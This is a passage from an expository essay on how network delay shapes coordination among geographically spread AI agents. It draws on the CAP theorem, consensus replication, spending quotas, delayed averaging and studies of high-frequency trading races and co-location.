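A partition is a fault that cuts a network into parts that cannot communicate. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a web service cannot be consistent, available and tolerant of partitions all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved a formal version of this, now called the CAP theorem, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. The theorem applies to asynchronous networks, in which machines have no clocks and messages can take any length of time. No method of reading and writing shared data on such a network can guarantee both availability and atomic consistency in all fair executions, including those in which the network loses messages.

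Availability here means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response, however late. Atomic consistency is another name for linearizability. In a fair execution, no part of the system stays stuck forever when it could act.

The proof resembles the argument about the flags. Suppose the network loses every message between Virginia and London. The Virginia agent sets its flag, and availability requires the system to confirm the change eventually. After the confirmation, the London agent reads the flag, and availability requires the system to answer. News of the change has not reached London, so the answer must be "no", which violates linearizability.

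Under the CAP theorem, a system can be both consistent and available while its network links work, and has to give up one of the two only when a partition occurs. Kleppmann notes that the common summary of CAP as a choice of two properties out of three is misleading, because designers can't choose to have no partitions.

Clocks help a little. Gilbert and Lynch proved that the impossibility remains even if every machine has a timer and messages either arrive within a known time or never arrive. But a machine with a timer can tell when a message is overdue, so a system can return linearizable data whenever all messages arrive, and old data only when some do not. Without clocks, even this compromise is impossible, because a machine can't distinguish a lost message from a late one. Gilbert and Lynch also described a central-node method that limits how long the effects of a fault last. Once messages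 have flowed without loss for longer than a set time, every later read reflects all changes made before that period.

Kleppmann's main objection to CAP is that its definition of availability sets no time limit, so a service that took a week to answer would count as available. Kleppmann prefers to treat a partition as a very long delay and to ask how much longer each operation takes when the network slows down. On this view, a broken cable and an ordinary ocean crossing differ only in the length of the delay, and a delay becomes too long for a fast agent much sooner than for a slow one.

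Kleppmann also describes PACELC, an extension of CAP that covers operation without a partition. If there is a partition (P), a system must trade availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it must trade latency (L) against consistency (C). PACELC is a way to classify systems and has no proof of its own, but the latency trade-off follows from results like the Lipton-Sandberg bound. A system can favour consistency in one case and not in the other. Yahoo's database PNUTS normally let users read a nearby copy that might be out of date, which favoured speed. If a partition cut off the site in charge of a record, PNUTS by default refused changes to that record, which favoured consistency.

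For AI agents spread across oceans, the second half matters more, because partitions are fairly rare but distance delays every operation that requires agreement.

### One decision by three regions

Many systems that need strict agreement use a form of consensus in which they keep several copies of their data, called replicas, and accept a decision once a majority of replicas has stored it. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one replica, so two conflicting decisions can't both pass. With three replicas, the system also survives the loss of any one.

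Suppose the bank keeps replicas in Virginia, London and Sydney, and that a round trip takes 80 ms between Virginia and London, 200 ms between Virginia and Sydney, and 260 ms between London and Sydney. One replica is the leader, which puts all requests in order. If the leader is in Virginia, a request from an agent in Sydney goes as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The Sydney agent sends its request to the leader. |
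| 100 ms | The leader in Virginia stores the request and sends it to the other two replicas. |
| 140 ms | The London replica stores it and replies. |
| 180 ms | London's reply reaches Virginia. Two of three replicas now have the request, so the decision is final. |
| 200 ms | The leader's message reaches the Sydney replica, which stores the request. |
| 280 ms | The Sydney agent receives confirmation. |

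The Sydney replica's reply doesn't reach Virginia until 300 ms, but the agent doesn't have to wait for it. The agent waits for the round trip to the leader plus the leader's round trip to its nearest fellow replica. At 17,000 tokens per second, an agent could write about 4,760 tokens, or seven pages, in 280 ms.

Moving the leader changes who waits. The last row of the next table shows the result of instead putting all three of the bank's replicas in neighbouring buildings in Virginia, with round trips of 2 ms between them.

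| Location of the leader | Wait for a majority | Virginia agent | London agent | Sydney agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 80 ms | 80 ms | 160 ms | 280 ms |
| London | 80 ms | 160 ms | 80 ms | 340 ms |
| Sydney | 200 ms | 400 ms | 460 ms | 200 ms |
| Virginia, with all replicas nearby | 2 ms | 2 ms | 82 ms | 202 ms |

Sydney is a poor place for the leader because it is far from both of the other replicas. If all requests came from Virginia or Sydney, more than 80% would have to come from Sydney for moving the leader there to reduce the average wait. A region that starts with good connections therefore tends to keep the leader, and agents that need frequent decisions have a reason to move nearby.

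The last row shows a stronger reason to put the replicas in one place. Putting them all in Virginia shortens the wait for everyone, including the agents in London and Sydney, because the majority no longer has to communicate across an ocean. But a single flood or power failure in Virginia could then stop the whole system. With replicas on three continents, Virginia and London could continue if Sydney were cut off, although agents in Sydney could make no changes. If London failed instead, the leader would have to wait for Sydney, and a Virginia agent's wait would rise from 80 to 200 ms.

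A system can handle plain reads and writes without a leader. Kleppmann gives the example of a method called ABD, in which each client waits for the fastest majority of replicas to respond. No site then has the advantage of being the leader, but an agent far from the others still waits longer. A single exchange would take 80 ms for an agent in Virginia or London and 200 ms for one in Sydney.

A system can also have several leaders. Kleppmann describes COPS, a database design with a leader in each data centre, which provides linearizability within a data centre and causal consistency between them. Agents at the same site would agree strictly with each other and learn of changes at other sites later, much like Hanson's forecast of tight groups inside looser ones. Agents at different sites could still make conflicting changes to the same record, so the design suits data that mostly concern one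 region.

All these calculations take the replicas' locations as given and assume that replicas may crash but never send false messages. They don't cover systems such as blockchains, whose operators choose their own locations for profit.

### Tasks that need no coordination

Machines can reach the correct final result on some tasks without coordinating, however late their messages arrive. According to the CALM theorem (for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), these are exactly the monotonic tasks, in which new information can add to the results but never overturn one. The database researcher Joseph Hellerstein conjectured the theorem in 2010, and Tom Ameloot, Frank Neven and Jan Van den Bussche proved a version for database queries the following year.

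Suppose agents in three regions search the bank's software for calls to an unsafe function. Each region adds what it finds to a list, and the regions merge their lists whenever they can. A late message from Sydney may make the final list longer, but it can't make an earlier entry wrong, so no agent has to wait for another.

Confirming that no unsafe calls remain, however, requires waiting until every region has finished. Even if Virginia and London have found none, a report still on its way from Sydney could overturn the conclusion. The editing flags pose the same problem, because an agent needs to know that the other agent has not set its flag.

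Computation "without coordination", in the theorem's sense, still requires messages. The lists must cross the ocean, and each region's list is incomplete until they arrive. CALM also gives no estimate of how much of an agent's work is monotonic. Gathering evidence, proposing repairs and finding errors are often monotonic, while choosing one repair, deleting a file or declaring a job finished usually is not. Agents that do mostly monotonic work have little need to cluster in one place, and they could limit their waiting to the moments when they must commit to something.

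### Splitting a global limit

A spending limit is not monotonic, because a payment that seems allowed may turn out to exceed the limit once news of other payments arrives. Suppose the bank lets its agents in Virginia, London and Sydney spend a combined 900 dollars a day on extra computing. If each region checked only its own copy of the total, each could spend 900 dollars before hearing from the others, for a total of 2,700. Sending every payment through the leader in Virginia would enforce the limit, but a Sydney agent would wait 280 ms for each payment.

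The bank can avoid most of this waiting by giving each region a quota of 300. A region approves payments immediately while its quota lasts. The total can't exceed 900, even if the regions lose contact for the whole day.

Suppose Virginia has spent 270 and then receives a request for 100. It has only 30 left, although the three regions still have 630 between them. Virginia can refuse, or it can request part of another region's quota. Suppose it requests 200 from London.

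| Event | Virginia's quota | London's quota | Sydney's quota | In transit | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Virginia spends 270 | 30 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 270 |
| London gives up 200 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 270 |
| Virginia receives the 200 | 230 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 270 |
| Virginia spends 100 | 130 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 370 |

Every row adds up to 900. London must reduce its quota before it sends the message. If the network loses the message, neither region can spend that 200 until they reconcile their quotas, but the money can't be spent twice. The request takes one round trip of 80 ms, so if each transfer lasts for 100 payments, the average wait is 0.8 ms per payment.

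Agents have to wait again as spending nears the limit. Suppose Virginia, London and Sydney each have 20 left and an agent in Virginia wants to spend 50. London can't cover the missing 30 alone, so Virginia also has to draw on Sydney, which takes 200 ms. If the link to Sydney is down, Virginia has to refuse a payment that the limit would allow.

Quotas don't contradict the Lipton-Sandberg bound, because they let a region spend safely without having the exact total. They work for anything that can be divided, such as money, computing time or a permitted number of emails, but not for something indivisible, such as permission to edit one file, which one site has to hold while the others request it. Quotas let agents stay spread out under a central limit, and they work best when the owner can predict roughly how much each region will need.

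### Averaging old values

Agents may also need to settle on a common number, such as a price or a fair share of the work. Control theorists call this consensus too, although there is no leader or vote. In the rule that Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse, each agent steadily moves its number towards those of the agents it is linked to, its neighbours:

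rate of change of an agent's number = sum over its neighbours of (neighbour's number − its own number)

If the links work in both directions and connect all the agents, directly or through others, their numbers converge on the average of the starting values. The speed depends on the pattern of links, which mathematicians describe with a matrix called the graph Laplacian. This matrix has one characteristic number, or eigenvalue, for each agent, and the second-smallest eigenvalue determines how fast the agents agree.

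The largest eigenvalue, λ, determines how much delay they can tolerate. Olfati-Saber and Murray had studied delays in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). If every comparison uses values that are one delay old, including the agent's own, the agents converge if and only if

delay < π ÷ (2λ)

With a longer delay, the agents overshoot. Suppose the agent in Virginia starts with the number 100 and the one in London with 0. Each moves its number towards the other's, but because they react to old values, they keep going after the numbers have met. They then reverse direction too late, and each swing is wider than the last.

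For two agents, λ is twice the rate at which each adjusts. With a delay of 40 ms, each agent's rate must stay below about 20 per second. At that limit, an agent that kept up its initial pace would close the whole gap in about 51 ms. In one building, with a delay of 0.1 ms, the agents could adjust 400 times as fast. If faster agents use their extra speed to adjust ten times as quickly, the distance over which they can average shrinks to a tenth.

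Olfati-Saber and colleagues compare two networks of 20 agents. On a ring where each agent has four neighbours, λ is 6.24, so the delay must be below 0.25 units of time. In a network that links randomly placed agents to those nearby, λ is 9.37 and the limit falls to 0.17. The random network also converges more slowly, because its second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.25, compared with 0.48 for the ring.

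The largest eigenvalue can't exceed twice the number of neighbours of the best-connected agent, so a hub can make a network far more sensitive to delay. If one central agent has 999 neighbours that have no other links, λ is 1,000, and the network tolerates less than 1/100 of the delay that a ring does. The hub can correct this by moving towards the average of its neighbours' numbers instead of adding up all the differences. But the final number then weights each agent by its number of neighbours, which gives the hub in this example half the total weight.

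Long-distance links can greatly speed up agreement. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that in a network of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, rewiring links at random can raise the second-smallest eigenvalue more than 1,500-fold compared with linking agents only to their nearest neighbours. A population in separate regions could therefore agree much faster with some links between the regions. But the delay bound assumes that all links have the same delay, and in a real network the long-distance links would be the slowest.

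The bound applies only to a particular averaging rule. Agents can always restore convergence by adjusting more slowly, and *Dynamic Consensus for Mobile Networks* (Spanos, Olfati-Saber and Murray, 2005) presents a version of the rule that tolerates any mixture of delays. Distance then limits how quickly a population can settle on a number but doesn't prevent it from settling. The rule is a poor model of agents that argue in words, and it assumes that all agents cooperate. If one agent never changes its number, everyone else converges on that number instead of the average.

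### Information that goes stale at the centre

An organization needs time to read messages as well as to send them, and the world can change while it reads. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He measured an organization's efficiency by the number of processors it uses and the time between receiving information and carrying out a decision.

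Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, applied the idea to a firm that must repeatedly estimate total demand at its sales offices. The firm can hire any number of managers, but each can combine only a few figures at a time. They call the resulting limit on how much recent information any one decision can use an "iron law of delay". If a manager combines at most k figures in a step that takes time s, a decision can use at most k^(d/s) figures from the last d units of time, with the exponent rounded down.

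If managers combine figures from 1,024 offices by adding them in pairs, they need ten steps, because each step halves the number of figures. More managers can't shorten this, so the total is always at least ten steps old, whereas each office could have acted on its own figure at once.

In another example from Van Zandt and Radner, many firms each choose the better of two projects. If one manager can compare two projects in a day, all the firms can decide in one day. If 1,000 of them merge and want the best 1,000 of their 2,000 projects, the comparisons depend on one another and take at least ten days, however many managers share the work.

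A central decision can still be worth waiting for. If every office observes the same underlying trend with random error, pooling their reports gives a better estimate, and Van Zandt and Radner prove that larger firms then do better despite the delay. If the offices' demands are unrelated, a report from one doesn't help estimate demand at the others, and firms above some size do worse. The two results measure the loss from an error differently, but the main difference is how much the offices can learn from each other. Agents watching one global market would therefore have more reason to pool their information than agents repairing unrelated programs.

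Adding layers of managers doesn't always help. In a 1996 version of the paper, Van Zandt and Radner point out that a manager can't process current data while working on a subordinate's report.

In *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, Van Zandt finds that the best hierarchies become smaller and more decentralized as their environment changes faster. Faster processing by managers has the opposite effect. AI agents could bring both changes, because they read reports quickly and also change the conditions other agents must respond to. The model doesn't determine which effect would be larger. It also leaves out geography and conflicts of interest between managers.

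Geography matters more when processing is fast. Suppose that agents combine 1,024 reports in pairs, which takes ten steps, and that every message takes 40 ms. If processing takes an hour per step, the work takes ten hours and the messages add less than half a second. If processing takes 10 ms per step, it takes 100 ms in total, while the messages take 400 ms. Putting all the agents in one building would remove nearly all of the message delay. But if the agents are in four regions with 256 reports each, they can combine the reports within each region first. That takes eight steps, and only the last two steps need messages across the ocean. The total is then about 180 ms, and each region has its own summary after 80 ms, so it can act on local matters before the global total is ready.

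## Observations of high-frequency trading

The theorems about shared data take the machines' locations as given. In financial markets, the owners of fast automated programs choose the locations, and they have paid to shorten the distances for decades. High-frequency trading is the rapid, fully automated buying and selling of shares and other financial instruments in large numbers. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes a speed contest that firms once measured in milliseconds and now measure in microseconds or even nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Firms have paid for microwave links and ocean cables, built trading rules into chips, and taken space next to exchanges and even on their roofs.

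### A race for one stale quote

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A new order trades immediately if its price meets the price of an offer in the book, and otherwise joins the list. If several offers have the same price, the oldest trades first.

Aquilina and colleagues trace an order through a modern exchange. It first reaches a gateway, a computer that checks the order and translates it. Many gateways work side by side, so a sequencer arranges their output into a single queue for each share. The matching engine takes messages from this queue one at a time, makes any trades and updates the order book. The exchange then sends private confirmations to the traders involved and public price data to everybody. Even when messages about a share arrive at the same time, one is processed first, so firms will pay the exchange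 for co-location, the right to put their machines next to the exchange's.

Suppose a dealer on the Nasdaq exchange in Carteret, New Jersey, offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index at $500.00 each. Futures contracts on the same index trade in Aurora, Illinois, about 1,180 km away. The futures price jumps, and the fund is now worth $500.05 a share. The dealer's offer is now a stale quote, an offer at an out-of-date price that other traders can still accept. The dealer tries to cancel it while other firms try to buy.

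| Time after the jump | Event in Carteret |
|---|---|
| 4,000 µs | The news arrives by microwave at the co-located machines of the dealer and two rivals. |
| 4,010 µs | The first rival's order to buy at $500.00 reaches the exchange. |
| 4,017 µs | The dealer's cancellation reaches the exchange. |
| 4,018 µs | The second rival's order reaches the exchange. |
| 5,900 µs | The news arrives by the fastest possible fibre. |

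The first rival buys the shares for $50 less than they are worth. The dealer receives a message that the cancellation came too late, and the second rival's order fails. A firm that relied on fibre would learn of the jump almost 2 ms after the race ended.

Economists call the profit from acting first on public news latency arbitrage. Dealers who lose money to faster traders recover it by widening the spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, which raises trading costs for other investors.

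Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) used exchange data with millisecond timestamps to show how these arbitrage opportunities arise. The prices of closely related securities normally move together, but this correlation breaks down at very short intervals. The price of a fund traded in New Jersey can't respond to a price change in Illinois for about 4 ms, so within any single millisecond the two prices move almost independently. They estimated that arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and the matching fund alone was worth about $75 million a year.

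Faster equipment doesn't remove the problem, because the problem comes from the exchange's rules, which treat time as continuous and process orders one at a time. If ten firms, including the dealer, saw the news at the same instant and were equally fast, the exchange would still process one message first, and the dealer would cancel its outdated quote before another firm traded on it only one time in ten.

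### Races in London

Ordinary market data can't show races between traders because they leave out the orders and cancellations that failed. Aquilina and colleagues used a complete record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, obtained by Britain's financial regulator under its legal powers. The record contained about 2.2 billion messages and covered the 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015. A single clock recorded when each message reached the outer edge of the exchange's system, the point after which a trader's own speed no longer matters.

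"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" counts a race when at least two participants try to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeds while another fails. Among the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, each company's shares had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. These races accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

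The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time a signal takes to travel 1 to 2 km through fibre. A firm otherwise as fast as the winner would therefore lose a typical race if its machine were 2 km farther from the exchange. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's because gateway processing times vary a little.

The average prize in a race was about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Six firms won 82% of all races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races together cost about half a penny per £100 traded, or £60 million a year in the United Kingdom, and that a market without them would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. Their worldwide estimate of about $5 billion a year is less certain, because it extends a pattern from nine weeks on one exchange to share markets with different rules,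 and their other assumptions give estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

### Being faster than the others

A firm could profit from speed because it gets more done, as an AI agent might, or only because it acts before its rivals. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these effects using the Swedish regulator's records of every trade in 25 large shares from 2010 to 2014. The records named the traders, and the researchers identified 16 high-frequency firms among them. They measured each firm's speed by the shortest times it took to make a new trade after somebody accepted one of its waiting offers.

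A firm's speed rank explained its revenue much better than its speed in microseconds did. After allowing for differences in strategy and risk, firms outside the fastest five earned about 11,000 kronor a day in these shares. Being in the top five added about 15,000, and being the fastest added another 25,000, for a total of roughly 51,000. The fastest firms earned no more per krona traded but won more of the trades.

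The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. Revenue still stayed concentrated in a few firms throughout the five years, which suggests that becoming faster was not enough for a firm to gain. New entrants were usually slower and more likely to leave.

Fast firms might also earn more because they are better run, so Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions, in 2011 and 2012, when the Stockholm exchange offered a faster co-location service. Three firms moved up in the speed ranking and four moved down. Revenue improved more at the firms that moved up than at those that moved down, which supports a causal effect of speed on revenue, but seven firms are too few to be conclusive.

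Many high-frequency firms didn't try to be fastest. Only about half reacted at speeds near the limit, and the average reaction time across all 16 firms stayed at about 25 ms. Moving a firm with that reaction time 100 km away from the exchange would add a millisecond to each round trip, making the firm about 4% slower. The same move would make a firm that reacts in 10 microseconds about a hundred times slower. The value of a short distance therefore varies greatly with the kind of work, even within one industry.

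### Rain on the microwave links

Between April 2010 and August 2012, new fibre and microwave links cut the one-way signal time between the Chicago and New York areas by about 3 ms. The links cost an estimated $500 million or more, including five years of operation. Microwaves travel through air faster than light travels through glass, and microwave towers can follow a straighter line than a cable. But heavy rain and snow disrupt the signal, and firms must then use fibre.

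Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, used the weather as a natural experiment. In 2011 and 2012, only a small group of firms had microwave access, partly because regulators limited the number of licences. A storm anywhere along the route removed those firms' lead of about 2 ms without affecting anyone else's connection. In an early draft, they combined rainfall data from 83 weather stations along the route with trades in 100 exchange-traded funds, in 15-minute intervals. Heavy rain or snow occurred in about a tenth of the intervals and lasted about 49 minutes on average.

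When rain disrupted the microwave links, dealers' losses to better-informed traders fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs by up to 5.2%. Bad weather might also have changed the mood of traders in Chicago and New York. To check whether this explained the declines, Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the analysis using only rain in Ohio, which all the microwave routes cross but where few financial firms work, and the results held.

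In the winter of 2012 to 2013, a microwave company began selling the latest prices from its network to any subscriber, and other companies did the same. After that, rain no longer had a measurable effect on trading costs, and those costs fell. The speed gap between firms had made trading more expensive, since costs fell both when rain slowed the fastest firms and when subscriptions let the others catch up.

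Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-frequency traders, read the results as a defence of the industry because the market recovered once the technology spread. That is a fair reading of this episode, but access to one technology didn't end the contest for speed. The London data, from more than two years later, still show races won by a few microseconds.

### One market at several sites

Most US share trading takes place in a few data centres in northern New Jersey. The distances in this table are calculated from the coordinates in *Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026).

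| Sites | Distance | One way at the speed of light | One way through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carteret (Nasdaq) to Secaucus (Cboe) | 27 km | 90 µs | 135 µs |
| Mahwah (New York Stock Exchange) to Secaucus | 33 km | 110 µs | 165 µs |
| Mahwah to Carteret | 56 km | 187 µs | 280 µs |
| New Jersey to Aurora (futures) | 1,180 km | 3,930 µs | 5,900 µs |

Trading firms cluster tightly at each site, but the sites haven't merged. The United States had 13 stock exchanges in early 2019, and Borrill counts 16 in 2026. If delay were the only consideration, the New Jersey exchanges could all move into one building, and the firms could stop paying for links between them.

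Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), in *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, attribute much of this to regulation. Traders normally prefer the exchange where most others already trade, which would tend to concentrate all trading on one exchange. Two sets of US rules work against this. Under "unlisted trading privileges", traders can buy a share on one exchange and sell it on any other, whichever exchange lists it. Regulation National Market System (Reg NMS) makes it easy to find and accept the best price on any exchange, and generally forbids trades at worse prices. A small exchange with a good price therefore still attracts orders.

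The exchanges also earn money from the race. Competition has pushed their trading fees down to about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade, or about $200 million a year in total. But a firm that wants to win races on an exchange has to buy fast access from that exchange. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three largest exchange groups earned about $1 billion in 2018 from co-location and fast data. An exchange that moved into a rival's building would have to share this business or rent space from a competitor.

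Trading firms can resist high prices by taking their orders elsewhere. Several large trading firms and brokers objected to rising co-location and data fees, so in January 2019 they announced plans for their own exchange, MEMX, which later opened.

Common ownership seems to bring exchanges together at the same site. During the rain study, the exchange company BATS operated in Weehawken and its competitor Direct Edge in Secaucus. Their four exchanges now belong to Cboe and, according to Borrill, are all in Secaucus. The New York Stock Exchange and two sister exchanges share Mahwah, and Nasdaq's three share Carteret. The number of large sites is closer to the number of large owners than to the number of exchanges.

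MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, interviewed 194 market participants for *Material Signals* and concluded that several central features of US share trading arose from past conflicts within the industry and could have turned out differently. The speed of light alone therefore can't be assumed to explain where trading sites are located.

Separate sites can also be much farther apart than those in New Jersey. The Swedish shares that Baron and colleagues studied had their main listing in Stockholm but also traded on three venues around London. A round trip between the two cities takes at least 14 ms through fibre, which is more than a thousand times the fastest firm's reaction time. Trading in these shares was about as dispersed as if it had been split equally between two venues.

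Firms deal with the separation by placing machines at several sites and connecting them. MacKenzie's *Be grateful for drizzle* (2014) reported that lasers were starting to carry stock prices through the air over New Jersey. The exchanges now sell wireless links themselves. *New Jersey Metro*, by New York Stock Exchange owner ICE, advertises wireless routes from Mahwah to Carteret and Secaucus, and Nasdaq sells wireless price data at its own site and the other two. Data centres that host traders also attract more of them. Data Center Frontier's *Equinix NY5, NY11 Data Centers Generate Digital, Economic Magnetism from NY-NJ* describes how Equinix, which runs the Secaucus campus, seeks out customers who will draw in others.

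Budish, Lee and Shim show that prices and the supply of shares across the exchanges behave almost as if there were one combined exchange. Over very short periods, however, machines at different sites act on different information, because a new price in Mahwah takes at least 187 microseconds to reach Carteret.

US rules refer to the best price "currently" available on all exchanges. Borrill argues that no such price exists. According to special relativity, if two prices change at different sites within less time than light takes to travel between them, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which changed first. This is correct but matters little in practice, because the exchanges don't move relative to one another and can use a common clock. The time that news of a price change takes to travel matters more, but even that has a small financial effect. Borrill cites a comparison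 in which the official best price matched one calculated from the exchanges' direct data 97% of the time, and the differences were worth $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trading.

### Trading from between two exchanges

A firm that trades on two distant exchanges might do better to put its machine between them. In *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010) calculated the best location for the machine for trades in which two related prices drift apart and then return to their usual relationship.

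Suppose a company's shares trade in both New York and London, which are 28 ms apart through straight fibre. The price rises in London but not in New York, so a trader wants to buy in New York and sell in London. A machine halfway between them receives the London price after 14 ms. It immediately sends an order to each city, and both orders arrive 28 ms after the price rose.

The best place isn't always the halfway point. Each exchange has a reversion speed, which measures how quickly a price there returns to normal after a disturbance. If the disturbances are brief and similar in size but opposite in direction, the calculation reduces to:

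distance from exchange A ÷ distance between A and B = reversion speed at B ÷ (reversion speed at A + reversion speed at B)

If prices return to normal three times as fast in New York as in London, the machine should be a quarter of the way from New York to London, so that its order reaches New York before the opportunity disappears. If prices return to normal equally fast in both cities, the machine should be halfway between them.

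Wissner-Gross and Freer applied this to every pair among 52 major exchanges. They had no direct measurements of reversion speed for these pairs, so they assumed that it is proportional to how actively each exchange's shares trade. Many of the resulting points are in the ocean. City A.M.'s *The optimal locations for HFT systems* reports that the best point for New York and London is off the coast of Newfoundland. According to *Physics could help financial traders* (2011), Wissner-Gross was considering nearby sites on land, such as Nova Scotia.

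The machine in the middle has no speed advantage. A machine in New York would receive the London price directly after 28 ms, just as the order from the middle arrived. It would also have the current New York price, whereas the order from the middle would be based on a New York price that was 28 ms old. Wissner-Gross and Freer accept that two machines at the exchanges could carry out any strategy agreed in advance.

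They favor the middle because a machine there could prove sooner that its orders offset each other. An exchange usually requires less capital from a trader whose purchases and sales offset. Machines in New York and London can't show this immediately, because each must wait 28 ms to confirm what the other has done. A single machine in the middle issues both orders, so a trusted inspector beside it could certify at once that they match. The benefit therefore depends on both exchanges accepting the certificate. More generally, a coordinator between two sites can give both of them matching instructions, but it can't react to news at either site sooner than a machine already there.

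No firm is publicly known to run such a machine. This is weak evidence that none does, because trading firms guard their methods closely. The potential market is also narrow. Bowie points out in *Meeting in the Middle* that a firm interested in a single foreign exchange could open a local office. Only firms that trade similar instruments on several distant exchanges would have a use for a site between them.

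Wissner-Gross and Freer also modeled a dense chain of markets, formed by many machines gathering along a route and trading with one another. In their model, slow price changes travel along the chain at well below the speed of light, and rapid changes fade before reaching the next market. This result is purely theoretical, since no such chain exists.

### Changing what a short distance is worth

Exchanges can reduce the advantage of a good location without moving any machines, most simply by giving every co-located customer a cable of the same length. Otherwise, a machine 100 metres closer to the matching engine would be half a microsecond ahead. The exchange can coil up the extra cable for the nearest machines. Firms then have no reason to compete for the best spot in the building, though they still have just as much reason to co-locate.

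Firms with equal cables can still look for advantages elsewhere. Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths* relays a report about a dispute at Eurex, a futures exchange in Frankfurt. Some traders sent the exchange streams of useless data to keep their connections ready, so that they could react slightly faster. Light travels about a metre in the 3.2 nanoseconds at stake.

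The exchange IEX imposes a delay of 350 microseconds, often called a speed bump, on incoming orders. In that time, a signal could travel through 70 km of fibre, which is farther than the distance between Mahwah and Carteret. The delay protects pegged orders, whose prices IEX adjusts automatically as the best price elsewhere changes. If the price changes in Mahwah, IEX can receive the new price and adjust a pegged order before a fast trader's order gets past the delay.

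Budish, Lee and Shim point out that IEX's delay protects only pegged orders that other traders can't see. A visible offer gets no protection, because a dealer's cancellation waits as long as a rival's order does. A firm that arrives 5 microseconds ahead of the others is still 5 microseconds ahead after the delay, so it gains from being close.

IEX's application to become an exchange drew 477 comment letters. The New York Stock Exchange argued the proposed rules would make IEX unfair, complex and opaque. Budish, Lee and Shim think such opposition reflected both legitimate doubts about the design and the established exchanges' wish to keep things as they were.

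**Delaying only one side.** The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed to delay orders that accept an existing offer, but not cancellations. A 350-microsecond delay of this kind would reverse the result of the race in Carteret, because the rival's order would take effect at 4,360 microseconds and the dealer's cancellation at 4,017. The trading firm Citadel objected that the plan discriminated against traders who mainly accept other people's offers. The objection has some merit, because a dealer who can always withdraw in time might advertise attractive prices with little risk of having to honour them when the market moves. The exchange withdrew its proposal and was later bought by the New York Stock Exchange's group.

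Budish, Cramton and Shim propose a larger change, batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a fixed period, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at a single price. In the Carteret example, the rivals' orders and the dealer's cancellation would probably arrive in the same batch, so the dealer could withdraw the offer even though its message came second. If the dealer failed to cancel, the rivals would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards the fund's new value of $500.05. A lead of a few microseconds would rarely help them.

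A slower firm would miss a batch only if news arrived so late that a faster firm could respond before the deadline and the slower one could not. If news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the chance of this is the slower firm's extra delay divided by the length of the batch.

| Extra delay | Possible cause | Batches missed at 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 µs | 2 km of additional fibre, one way | 0.01% |
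| 2 ms | fibre instead of microwave from Chicago | 2% |
| 10 ms | a round trip to a machine 1,000 km away | 10% |

An extra 10 microseconds of delay could lose a firm most races under continuous trading, but would lose it only one in 10,000 under batch auctions. A firm 1,000 km away would still have some reason to move closer, though hardly anyone would pay to save the last few microseconds.

Batch auctions delay orders by 50 ms on average, and a trader who needs to buy in one market and sell in another is exposed to price changes during that time. If only one exchange adopted batch auctions, races would continue at the others. Budish, Lee and Shim still expect traders to use a batch exchange if one existed. They think the main obstacle is that established exchanges would lose the income from selling speed. In early 2019, all 13 US exchanges still traded continuously, although the head of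 the US securities regulator had expressed interest in batch auctions almost five years earlier.

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

In trading, the first message to arrive can take the entire prize, and one that arrives 10 microseconds later may get nothing. An agent that repairs software gains nothing by finishing 10 microseconds before another agent. Distance only makes it wait for replies, and ten replies from across the Atlantic take less than a second in total. Its owner might accept that delay for years, whereas a trading firm with the same delay would lose every race.

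Traders also gather to be near a matching engine rather than each other. Firms with machines in the same building are usually competitors that try not to share information and rarely work together. Their clustering is therefore good evidence that agents will gather near a shared service that rewards quick access, but poor evidence about agents that gather to work together.

Trading programs are also much simpler than AI agents. At 17,000 tokens per second, a language model takes about 59 microseconds to produce one token, which is longer than the typical London race lasts. A language model could write or revise the trading rules from anywhere, but a far simpler program next to the exchange would have to apply them.

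The comparison with high-frequency trading works best when agents compete for something that goes to whoever asks first, such as a paid job on a public list or a block of cheap computing time. Agents would then have the same reason as traders to move next to the machine that handles the requests. The owner of that machine could remove most of the incentive by collecting requests for a tenth of a second and choosing among them by price or at random.

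## Models and simulations of blockchain operators choosing locations

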